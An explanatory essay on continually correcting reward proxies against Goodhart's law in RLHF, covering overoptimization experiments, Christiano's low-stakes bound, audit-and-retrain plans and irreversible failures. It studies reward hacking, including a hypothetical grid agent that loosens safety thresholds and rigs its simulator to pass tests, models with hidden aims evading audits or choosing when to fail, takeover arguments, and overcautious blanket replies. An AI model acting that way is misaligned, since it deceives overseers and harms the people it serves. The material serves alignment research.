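# Continual correction of proxies as an answer to Goodhart's law

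## What is a proxy, and why does optimizing it separate it from its target?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of a target, which is what they want but cannot measure directly. For example, a city may want traffic to move freely on all its roads but record speeds only on the highways because monitoring every street is too expensive. Highway speed is then a proxy for free movement across the whole city. The two usually rise and fall together, but a traffic controller rewarded only for highway speed can raise it by holding cars back on local streets. This example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a study that trained software agents on nine deliberately faulty objectives in four environments.

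Chatbot training has the same structure. Developers want answers that help readers, but no instrument measures helpfulness. They therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers human judges prefer, and use its score as the proxy. The chatbot being trained is the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. The traffic controller follows a policy too. An exploit is a behaviour that raises the proxy score without serving the target, such as holding cars on local streets. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples from language models, including long, confident answers that score well without helping more, and repeated rare word fragments that happen to raise the score.

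Goodhart divergence is the widening gap between a proxy and its target as optimization proceeds. One response is to keep correcting the proxy during training. Whether this can work depends on why the gap opens.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from 1996, and Lambert credits it to Keith Hoskin. In that adage, "target" means the measure, or proxy, that people aim at.

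Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that the adage runs together.

Regressional Goodhart arises because an imperfect proxy equals the target plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and ends up with some tall people who play less well than their height suggests.

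Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a system into a region where the relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads accurately in ordinary weather may read low in a storm beyond its design limits.

In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the relationship between the proxy and its target. If a planner uses a model of local wind speeds to decide where to build many windmills, the windmills may slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.

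In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals responds to the proxy. In a story that may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These mechanisms differ a good deal in how much harm they do. Take the regressional case with independent, normally distributed noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out that each additional point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much of the target:

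Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the target does, the fraction is one half, so the proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two. The target still rises whenever the proxy does, so more optimization is still better than less. This depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, a higher proxy score goes with a lower target value among the highest-scoring cases.

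*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for correction because Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional effect is unavoidable for every inexact metric. If it counts as Goodhart's law, correction cannot eliminate the problem the law describes, and the realistic aim is to prevent the other three mechanisms from turning an overestimate into a loss.

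### How human feedback becomes a proxy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgments. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and described the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. This model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and human judges say which they prefer. Comparisons have an advantage over numerical marks because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people assign marks inconsistently. Their comparisons are not very consistent either. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 per cent.

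The next step turns these choices into a score. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It assigns each answer a number r and supposes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero.

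During policy training, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this. No person judges the answers at this stage, so human preferences enter only through the reward model, whose training data came from an earlier version of the policy.

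For that reason developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the form that Coste and colleagues use, the policy receives for answer a to question q

R(q, a) − β · log( π(a|q) / π₀(a|q) )

where R is the reward model's score, π(a|q) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π₀(a|q) is the probability that the initial model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable as before loses about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved, and the whole term is known as the KL penalty. OpenAI's stated purpose for it was "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

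Two later methods change this setup but still rely on a proxy. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, while Constitutional AI reduces human labelling by having a model criticize and revise its own outputs against written principles. Recorded preferences, or a model's reading of the principles, stand in for what the developers want, and Lambert notes that direct methods remain prone to overoptimization.

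### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising proxy score stops improving the target and begins to harm it. Detecting it requires measuring the target throughout training, and collecting that many human labels costs too much. Gao and colleagues instead simulated human judgments with a fixed reward model of six billion parameters, the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

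The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a time, peaked, and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. In the first formula, the gain over the initial policy peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, but these points can't be identified from the proxy score.

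Gao and colleagues connect α with the taxonomy's regressional effect, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy from the start, and β mainly with the extremal effect, which bends the curve downward. Answer length illustrates the extremal effect. If the longer answer was always better in the original comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and at some point beyond the lengths in those comparisons, the extra length stops adding anything. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves bent down later.

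In the same experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The paper cautions that this finding may depend on its settings. Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization with the penalty alone, but only by making it strong enough to markedly reduce final performance.

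The gold model is correct by definition, so the simulation leaves out the errors that human judges make. Some evidence of the same pattern comes from human data. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second.

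Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores are no longer a reliable sign of better responses.

### From divergence to catastrophe

Most known exploits are harmless or irritating. The argument that they could become disastrous rests on what happens as optimization grows stronger. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value, only some of which the proxy includes. For example, the designers of a recommendation system might reward advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. The system can then shift resources from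 the omitted attributes to the included ones. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if returns diminish in the right way and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off without limit.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. It derives a lower bound on the number of bits a designer must supply before a highly capable agent can maximize such an objective safely. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper's rough estimate is millions or billions of terabytes. In one example, an agent manages code for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and passed simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that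 trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The bound relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. The paper relaxes this assumption only to the case where an agent generalizes perfectly within known clusters of outcomes and not at all between them.

In both papers, the disastrous result applies to a proxy fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues write that designers can typically patch a reward function against any particular failure once they have identified it, and that the difficulty is listing all the failures beforehand. They leave open whether continually updating the objective would avert the catastrophe.

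### The correction loop

Continual correction drops the assumption that the proxy is fixed. Developers optimize the policy against the current proxy for a while, then sample its outputs. A person or another model judges the samples, and the developers use the judgments to repair the proxy before they resume optimizing.

For answer length, the loop would begin with a policy whose answers have grown to several pages and a reward model that still gives a higher score for every extra line. Evaluators compare pairs of these long answers and mostly pick the shorter one. After training on these comparisons, the reward model stops rewarding length beyond a certain point, so the policy can raise its score further only by changing something else. The correction works because the new judgments cover outputs that the current policy produces. It extends the validated range, meaning the kinds of output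 on which someone has checked the proxy against trusted judgments.

The loop takes three forms, which developers can combine. In a refresh, they retrain the reward model at intervals on new judgments of the current policy's outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* presents RLHF as a process that can repeat in this way, and Gao and colleagues prefer repeated refreshes to a single round and give a formula for the expected gain. Online feedback shortens the interval by collecting judgments during training. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent might also ask the designer about outcomes whose value it is unsure of. In retraining on exploited cases, developers search for outputs that score well but serve the target badly, label them as failures, and add them to the training data of the reward model or the policy. All three forms change the policy, which changes the data available for the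 next repair. The theory of performative prediction studies this circularity.

A proxy can be off target nearly all the time even if every repair to it works. Suppose the developers notice the length exploit after a month and fix it in a week. The policy then drifts towards a tone of unwarranted confidence, which takes them another month to notice and another week to fix. Both repairs worked, but for most of those ten weeks users were reading output from a policy that was exploiting one fault or the other. A stricter criterion for success is that the gap between the proxy and its target stays small the whole time optimization continues.

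Developers can keep the gap between a proxy and its target small just by optimizing less. Marklund and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a sufficiently constrained agent can improve on the starting point even when the designer conveys very little about the true goal, but they add that the constraint also caps the value the agent can produce. To improve on early stopping, continual correction has to allow further optimization while the target keeps rising. It can't reduce the gap to zero, because regressional noise affects every inexact proxy. A workable reading of a "small" gap is that the target keeps improving along with the proxy score, and the overestimate stays within a margin the developers chose beforehand. In a simulation, developers can check this directly with the gold reward model. Outside one, they have to estimate the gap from evaluators' judgments, which they also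 use to repair the proxy.

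## What is the argument that continual correction is enough?

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a formal argument that retraining can keep the total harm from an AI system's mistakes small. It applies to situations he calls low-stakes, in which a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets unfamiliar inputs, but its developers keep collecting data on its decisions and retraining it, so it adapts before the mistakes add up to much. The developers do not have to foresee the hard cases because they can train on them as they arise.

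### The low-stakes bound

Let T be the number of decisions the system makes. The retraining latency, k, is also counted in decisions, so the developers can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. Let ρ (rho) be the largest loss that a single decision can cause. This includes later consequences, so deleting a company's backups can cause a large loss even if nothing else goes wrong that day.

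Christiano's goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's, meaning one that does what its designers want, by no more than the order of

ρ · k · √T

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates this bound and uses it in a plan for supervising AI research agents.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each of which can lose at most 1 unit, and its retraining latency is 10 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, it loses at most 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions the limit rises to 10,000 units, but the average falls to 0.01. Doubling the latency doubles the limit. The limit, ρk√T, is informative only once T exceeds k², because until then it is no smaller than ρT, the loss if every decision went as badly as possible. This takes more than 100 decisions with a latency of 10, and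 more than a million with a latency of 1,000.

The bound is useless if a single decision can lose everything. Suppose the company has 10,000 units to lose and could lose them all in one decision. The formula then gives a bound of 10 million units, a thousand times what the company has.

### How the derivation works

Christiano works through the case k = 1 and says that longer latencies are basically the same. Write Uₜ(y) for the expected total value if the system gives output y at decision t and then behaves as an aligned system for ever after. Let yₜ be the output the system really gives and yₜ* the one an aligned system would give in its place. Then

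Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*) = Uₜ(yₜ)

because both sides describe the same history, with the system's real outputs up to decision t and aligned ones from then on. The total loss therefore breaks up into one term per decision:

total loss = sum over t of [ Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ) ]

For instance, suppose aligned behaviour throughout is worth 100. The system's first decision lowers that to 98 even if everything afterwards goes well, its second leaves it there, and its third lowers it to 97. The total loss is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

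Each term compares two answers to the same input, which is the kind of comparison online learning theory studies. An online learner makes a decision, receives feedback on it and adjusts. Its regret is the total amount by which it does worse than some comparison model. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, each adjustment moves the model a small step in the direction that would have improved the latest result. Small steps make the model slow to improve, which adds regret proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size. Large steps make it overreact to single cases, which adds regret proportional to ηT. The sum is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√T, which makes the regret proportional to √T.

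This proof requires a convex loss, which roughly means that the training problem is shaped like a single bowl, so small downhill steps lead to the best solution. Neural networks do not have this property, so Christiano's case for them is heuristic. He reasons that if gradient descent fails to find the best model, this limits the aligned model as well as the unaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He knew of no experiments that contradicted this argument and said he would revise his view if some did.

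The derivation also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the developers can score each output by its true effect on Uₜ, or at least without bias. Christiano accepts that nobody can do this, since the best decision may depend on facts that people only learn years later. He would settle for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people know at the time.

This assumption matters most to whether correction keeps a proxy on target. Christiano wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he argues that in low-stakes settings a developer who solves it can leave the rest to retraining. He does not claim that repeated repairs turn a bad objective into a good one. Suppose the evaluators share a bias that causes a loss of 0.2 units per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the total loss is 2,000 units, twice the limit in the first example, and it grows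 in proportion to T instead of √T. More retraining only fits the system more closely to the biased judgments.

Finally, the argument assumes that harm is slow and reversible. AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people before the next update. Even if developers retrain often, the latency k has to include everything that delays a repair, including the time evaluators take to notice an exploit.

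Christiano warns that the outcome can be terrible even when all of this holds. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people did not understand what the systems were doing, because each step could make things worse without anyone recognising it as a mistake.

### Designing a low-stakes deployment

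Developers can partly choose how high the stakes are. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe an AI company using an agent for research inside a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for, say, 12 hours on a problem that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a report, and the developers reset the datacentre. The isolation limits what any one action can do, and the resets limit how many harmful actions the agent can combine.

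The developers keep training the agent. Two models debate whether each of its actions was right, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the developers retrain on the results every k steps. A report must also win several debates in a row before anyone uses it. Nobody can tell in advance where the judge will go wrong, so the sketch treats every remaining error as if a hostile system had chosen it to do the most harm. The developers must then show that the permitted share of errors is too small to cause an unacceptable outcome.

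The sketch depends on research that does not yet exist. Developers would need evidence that the model had not avoided certain strategies during training so that they wouldn't be reinforced, and they would need human judgments with little systematic error. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument on this basis today. They also say the part that relies on continued training fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can cause great harm.

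### Correcting the model before release

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes an engineering plan based on correction for early artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay argues that developers who cannot yet solve alignment can still learn to catch misalignment and fix it.

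The developers fine-tune a model with ordinary methods and audit it at several points. They might examine its internal representations, try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, change the procedure and train again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or until they decide to change the plan because the same kind of failure keeps recurring. They continue monitoring after release, and if they find a serious warning sign, they look for the cause again. This process has worked in part on a small scale. Evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed that the model was exploiting the scoring of coding tasks, and changes to fine-tuning partly fixed the problem.

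Anthropic's hypothesis is that the loop is fairly likely to end after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned. The second claim depends on how well the audits detect misalignment, whereas Christiano's argument is about average losses. The essay concedes that no single audit method is good enough to rely on, so it proposes about half a dozen largely independent ones, on the view that a model with roughly human abilities could not evade them all.

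However, repetition weakens the tests. Suppose every retrained model is still misaligned and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing all the audits. Over 50 rounds, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the developers would stop at that one. Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure, and thinks developers with a full set of excellent audits could plausibly run the loop thousands of times, while those with only two or three audits might, with bad luck, go wrong after a few rounds. It also expects both parts of the hypothesis to weaken once models are much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that by then earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research.

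### Does the reward model have to be robust?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, grants that continuing human feedback helps, but warns that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. Machine learning systems fail on inputs chosen to mislead them. Even KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, lost 97 per cent of its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it, and training that opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A reward model is likely to have similar weaknesses, and RLHF trains the policy to find them.

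In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that the reward model only needs to reflect people's preferences about the outputs the current policy produces, rather than every possible output, and only well enough to last until the next update. Each round of feedback makes it safe to optimize a little further. On this view, only the people who judge the outputs have to be hard to fool. A fragile reward model just means that developers need more feedback for the same result, and the critic expected larger models to need less feedback.

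A participant who shared FAR.AI's concern accepted much of this. He thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. But he worried about how much feedback continual correction would take. The amount might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if one correction teaches the reward model about a whole family of exploits, but exponentially if evaluators have to correct most exploits one by one. He pointed out that deliberately training models on misleading inputs makes them more robust but still leaves them vulnerable, and he saw no reason for RLHF to do better by accident. He also expected training to need more feedback when developers want a policy to exceed human ability, because it then has to teach new skills instead of drawing out those the base model already has.

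They also disagreed about what happens to the policy while it exploits a fault. The critic thought the only harm was wasted training. The other participant feared that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, could build up a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later penalties might teach that part to hide instead of removing it.

He therefore suggested rolling the policy back. Developers would train it against the current reward model, collect human judgments of the result and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its last saved version and train it again with the updated reward model, moving on only when evaluators approved of the result. This discards whatever the policy learned from the exploit, which ordinary correction leaves in place. He expected rollback to use much more feedback and suggested measuring how much more, to estimate how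 serious a problem fragile reward models really are.

The critic asked how the extra expense would improve safety, since he saw no important danger in these exploits. Developers could test whether it does by comparing policies trained with and without rollback on situations that were absent from both policies' training. But rollback protects only against exploits that evaluators recognise. If they approve of an exploit, it remains in the policy, and repeated attempts to win their approval create the same selection pressure that Anthropic describes for audits.

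### The first irreversible failure

The critic said he was assuming low stakes throughout. Without that assumption, a simpler objection to continual correction is that developers can't retrain a system after it has done something they can't undo.

In a version of this problem from learning theory, an agent has to choose between actions it has never tried, one of which leads permanently to a good state and another to a bad one. Learning can't help, because the agent can only find out which is which by choosing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and notes that some definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as a success, because all its actions there are equally bad and it therefore does as well as possible from then on.

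A low average error rate is also the wrong standard when one error is fatal. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff of each decision as its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. A system that is 99.9 per cent safe at every decision has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

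Plaut and colleagues then let the agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could always avoid one. The agent does better if advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones and if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by standard methods. As the number of decisions grows, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls to zero. They thus show that feedback can protect against irreversible errors if it arrives before the action, but the correction loop collects its judgments afterwards.

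An AI system might also choose when to fail. In a forum debate, one participant argued that learning during deployment offers no more protection than ordinary training. Updating a model for a thousand steps and then letting it act is the same as training it for a thousand steps and then deploying it, and the next update doesn't help in either case if the next action is catastrophic. Another participant replied that a model with hidden aims would at least face a constant threat of modification, which should make it less likely to act on them. The first agreed that this might make such an act harder, but doubted that delay was good in itself, because people would lose the warning they get when a model misbehaves early, in ways they can recover from.

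Some defenders would raise the stakes gradually, allowing each new policy only a small KL divergence from one that people already trust. But KL divergence averages over everything the policy does, so a policy that behaves differently in one situation in a million may barely change it. One critic noted that every safe policy may have a dangerous one close by, and that a limit that works against random errors may fail against a system that searches for ways around it.

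Other defenders expect developers to get many chances to correct mistakes. One argued in a recent debate that AI systems will take on responsibility gradually, as a person might run a town before a province. In his view, a system with hidden aims would have to conceal them perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes at everything else. Developers would therefore probably see larger and larger failures and could learn from each, though he allowed that they might explain the failures away. A commenter looking back on Christiano's argument went further and considered low-stakes alignment close enough to solved to declare victory, without expecting a formal proof.

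*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the background to much of this debate. It argues that everyone would die if anyone built superhuman AI with anything like present techniques. Its supporters reply to defenders of continual correction that the stage that matters is different in kind, because developers can test a system only while it is too weak to take control, and a system that could take control would face a choice that none of its predecessors had. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, from January 2026, illustrates this with an inventor who can learn from simpler steam-powered machines but dies if the first full engine has a fault. He may well leave out the brakes because he has never heard of them.

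*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from late 2025, explains in more detail how correction could stop before the underlying problems are fixed. It compares AI developers with shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and drag, but to prepare for the storm, the builders need a theory of what waves, salt and rust will do. AI developers lack such a theory. Their easiest repair is to train against examples of the failure, which may remove the visible behaviour but leave its cause in place. Once they have patched everything they can see, their tests show nothing further to correct.

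Developers could keep testing and retraining a system slowly throughout the change in conditions, so that they face the resulting problems a few at a time. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that a system with the abilities of an expert researcher would recognise many of the tests and could pass them whatever its aims. A commenter suggested that the system might instead notice its own flaws as they emerged and report them while it still wanted to be corrected. The post's writer agreed that this could happen, but expected most changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. He thought this path to advanced AI was almost certain to fail, but he based that estimate on imagining how hypothetical designs could go wrong, and he admitted that this method can exaggerate the danger.

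## Does refreshing a reward model with new feedback keep it accurate?

Christiano's argument for low-stakes settings assumes that developers can score each output without bias. But in RLHF, the scores come from a reward model that becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In experiments, refreshing the reward model keeps it useful for longer, though the gains shrink after a few rounds. How well refreshing works depends largely on whether developers keep the old data and what they do with a policy that has already learned an exploit.

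### Early practice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected feedback throughout training. While their agents practised Atari games and simulated robot control, people watched pairs of clips of the agents' behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. Meanwhile, the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The researchers asked for comparisons most often at the beginning and roughly halved the rate as training time doubled.

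Collecting all the comparisons at the start gave poor results. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the game's true reward, and the agent's behaviour had moved away from what the early clips showed. The judgments in this test came from the game's own scoring instead of from people, so human error did not affect the result.

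Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regularly refreshed the reward models used to train chatbots at Anthropic. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training data there. A policy trained to score well should produce the kind of answers that were missing. So about once a week they had crowdworkers talk to the newest policies, added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies, rather than continuing to train the previous week's policy. They also deployed several saved versions at once to keep the new data diverse, because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied.

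Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies, but these were also trained with about 20 per cent more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another using the same number of comparisons, split equally among answers from the early models, from models that picked the best of several candidate answers, and from the refreshed policies. With everything else the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that refreshing helps because of which answers people judge, not just because it adds data, though the test covered only helpfulness.

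The new comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74 per cent of the time for answers from the early models, 70 per cent for the best-of-several answers and 67 per cent for answers from the refreshed policies. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. Even with the refreshes, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training did not match the reward models' predictions.

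An earlier stage of the project shows that the kind of judgment matters too. To explore harmful behaviour, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but little about what a good reply to a difficult request looks like. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much, since a flat refusal already counted as harmless. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

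Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million comparisons in 14 batches, switching to better versions of the model to produce the answers as those versions became available. The share of pairs that annotators called nearly equal rose sharply over the batches, while the share with a clear winner fell. Meta also kept 1.5 million older comparisons from open sources in the training mixture throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

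Current practice at AI companies is harder to establish. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes repeated refreshes as widespread in industry, but the company papers it cites for this include two from 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and one by Bai and colleagues. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders did not have full access to the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results, and offers an open version of the procedure. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow, and in 2026 research connected with Anthropic was still aimed at reducing the number of expert judgments needed.

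### A formula for repeated refreshes

Gao and colleagues use their overoptimization curve to estimate how much refreshing should help. In a single round of reinforcement learning, the gold score was d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose that developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. One round then covers a distance of d/k and adds

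(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold score. Adding up all k rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing therefore raises the score by βd log k over a single round of the same total length.

With one round and illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at about 3.1 when d is about 10.3, then falls to zero at d = 28. With four rounds, the score is about 7.4 at d = 10.3 and keeps rising until it peaks at about 12.4 when d is about 41. Both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs are four times their one-round values.

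The factor of four follows from the assumptions. Each of the four reward models supports 10.3 units of useful optimization and adds 3.1 to the score. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, so the fourth reward model is as hard to exploit as the first. They also assume that the distances add up, because in their reinforcement learning runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

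Gao and colleagues say that the result holds only up to some maximum number of rounds. Without a limit, the formula would imply unlimited improvement, which can't be right. Developers could keep adding rounds of length 10.3, or they could hold the total distance fixed and divide it into ever shorter rounds. With the total fixed at d = 10.3, each doubling of the number of refreshes would add another 2.1 points, however many there had been already. Their original curve probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite, and the predictions for very short rounds depend on that part of the curve. They left it to later research to find the limit and test the assumptions.

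The term αd, which Gao and colleagues link to the regressional effect, does not contain k, so refreshing leaves it unchanged. Each new reward model is still inexact and overstates the target's gains, even on familiar outputs.

Refreshing could even make regressional error worse. As a policy improves, its answers may become more alike in quality, which would fit the near-ties in Meta's data. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and starts with the same variance as the target, so that the target gains half a point for each point of proxy score. If the target's variance among the answers then drops by three quarters and the noise stays the same, the gain falls to a fifth of a point. Developers can offset this with more judgments or larger reward models, but neither is the same as refreshing more often.

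### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran the kind of test that Gao and colleagues had called for. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every setup eight times with different random seeds.

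With the best method of combining the data, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. The difference was largest far from the starting point. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 (d of about 14), the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero. After four rounds it stayed positive there, even with the weaker methods.

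For most methods, however, the gains became small after about three rounds. A constant α and β would not produce this pattern. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every arrangement. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the distributions grew closer at first, then moved apart again at high KL divergence. A refresh thus extended the range in which the reward model was accurate, but further training took the policy out of that range.

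Pooling the comparisons from all rounds brought the biggest improvement. Training each reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on a sample of constant size from all rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round, even though neither used more data per reward model. This agrees with Anthropic's controlled comparison, where judging the right outputs helped by itself and having more judgments helped further. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the larger training set. Their batches were small, which may have made size matter more than usual. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

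Pooling means each new reward model takes more compute to train, so Wolf and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to retain what earlier ones had learned. They tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. None matched pooling with the small reward models, but with the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to it by the fourth round.

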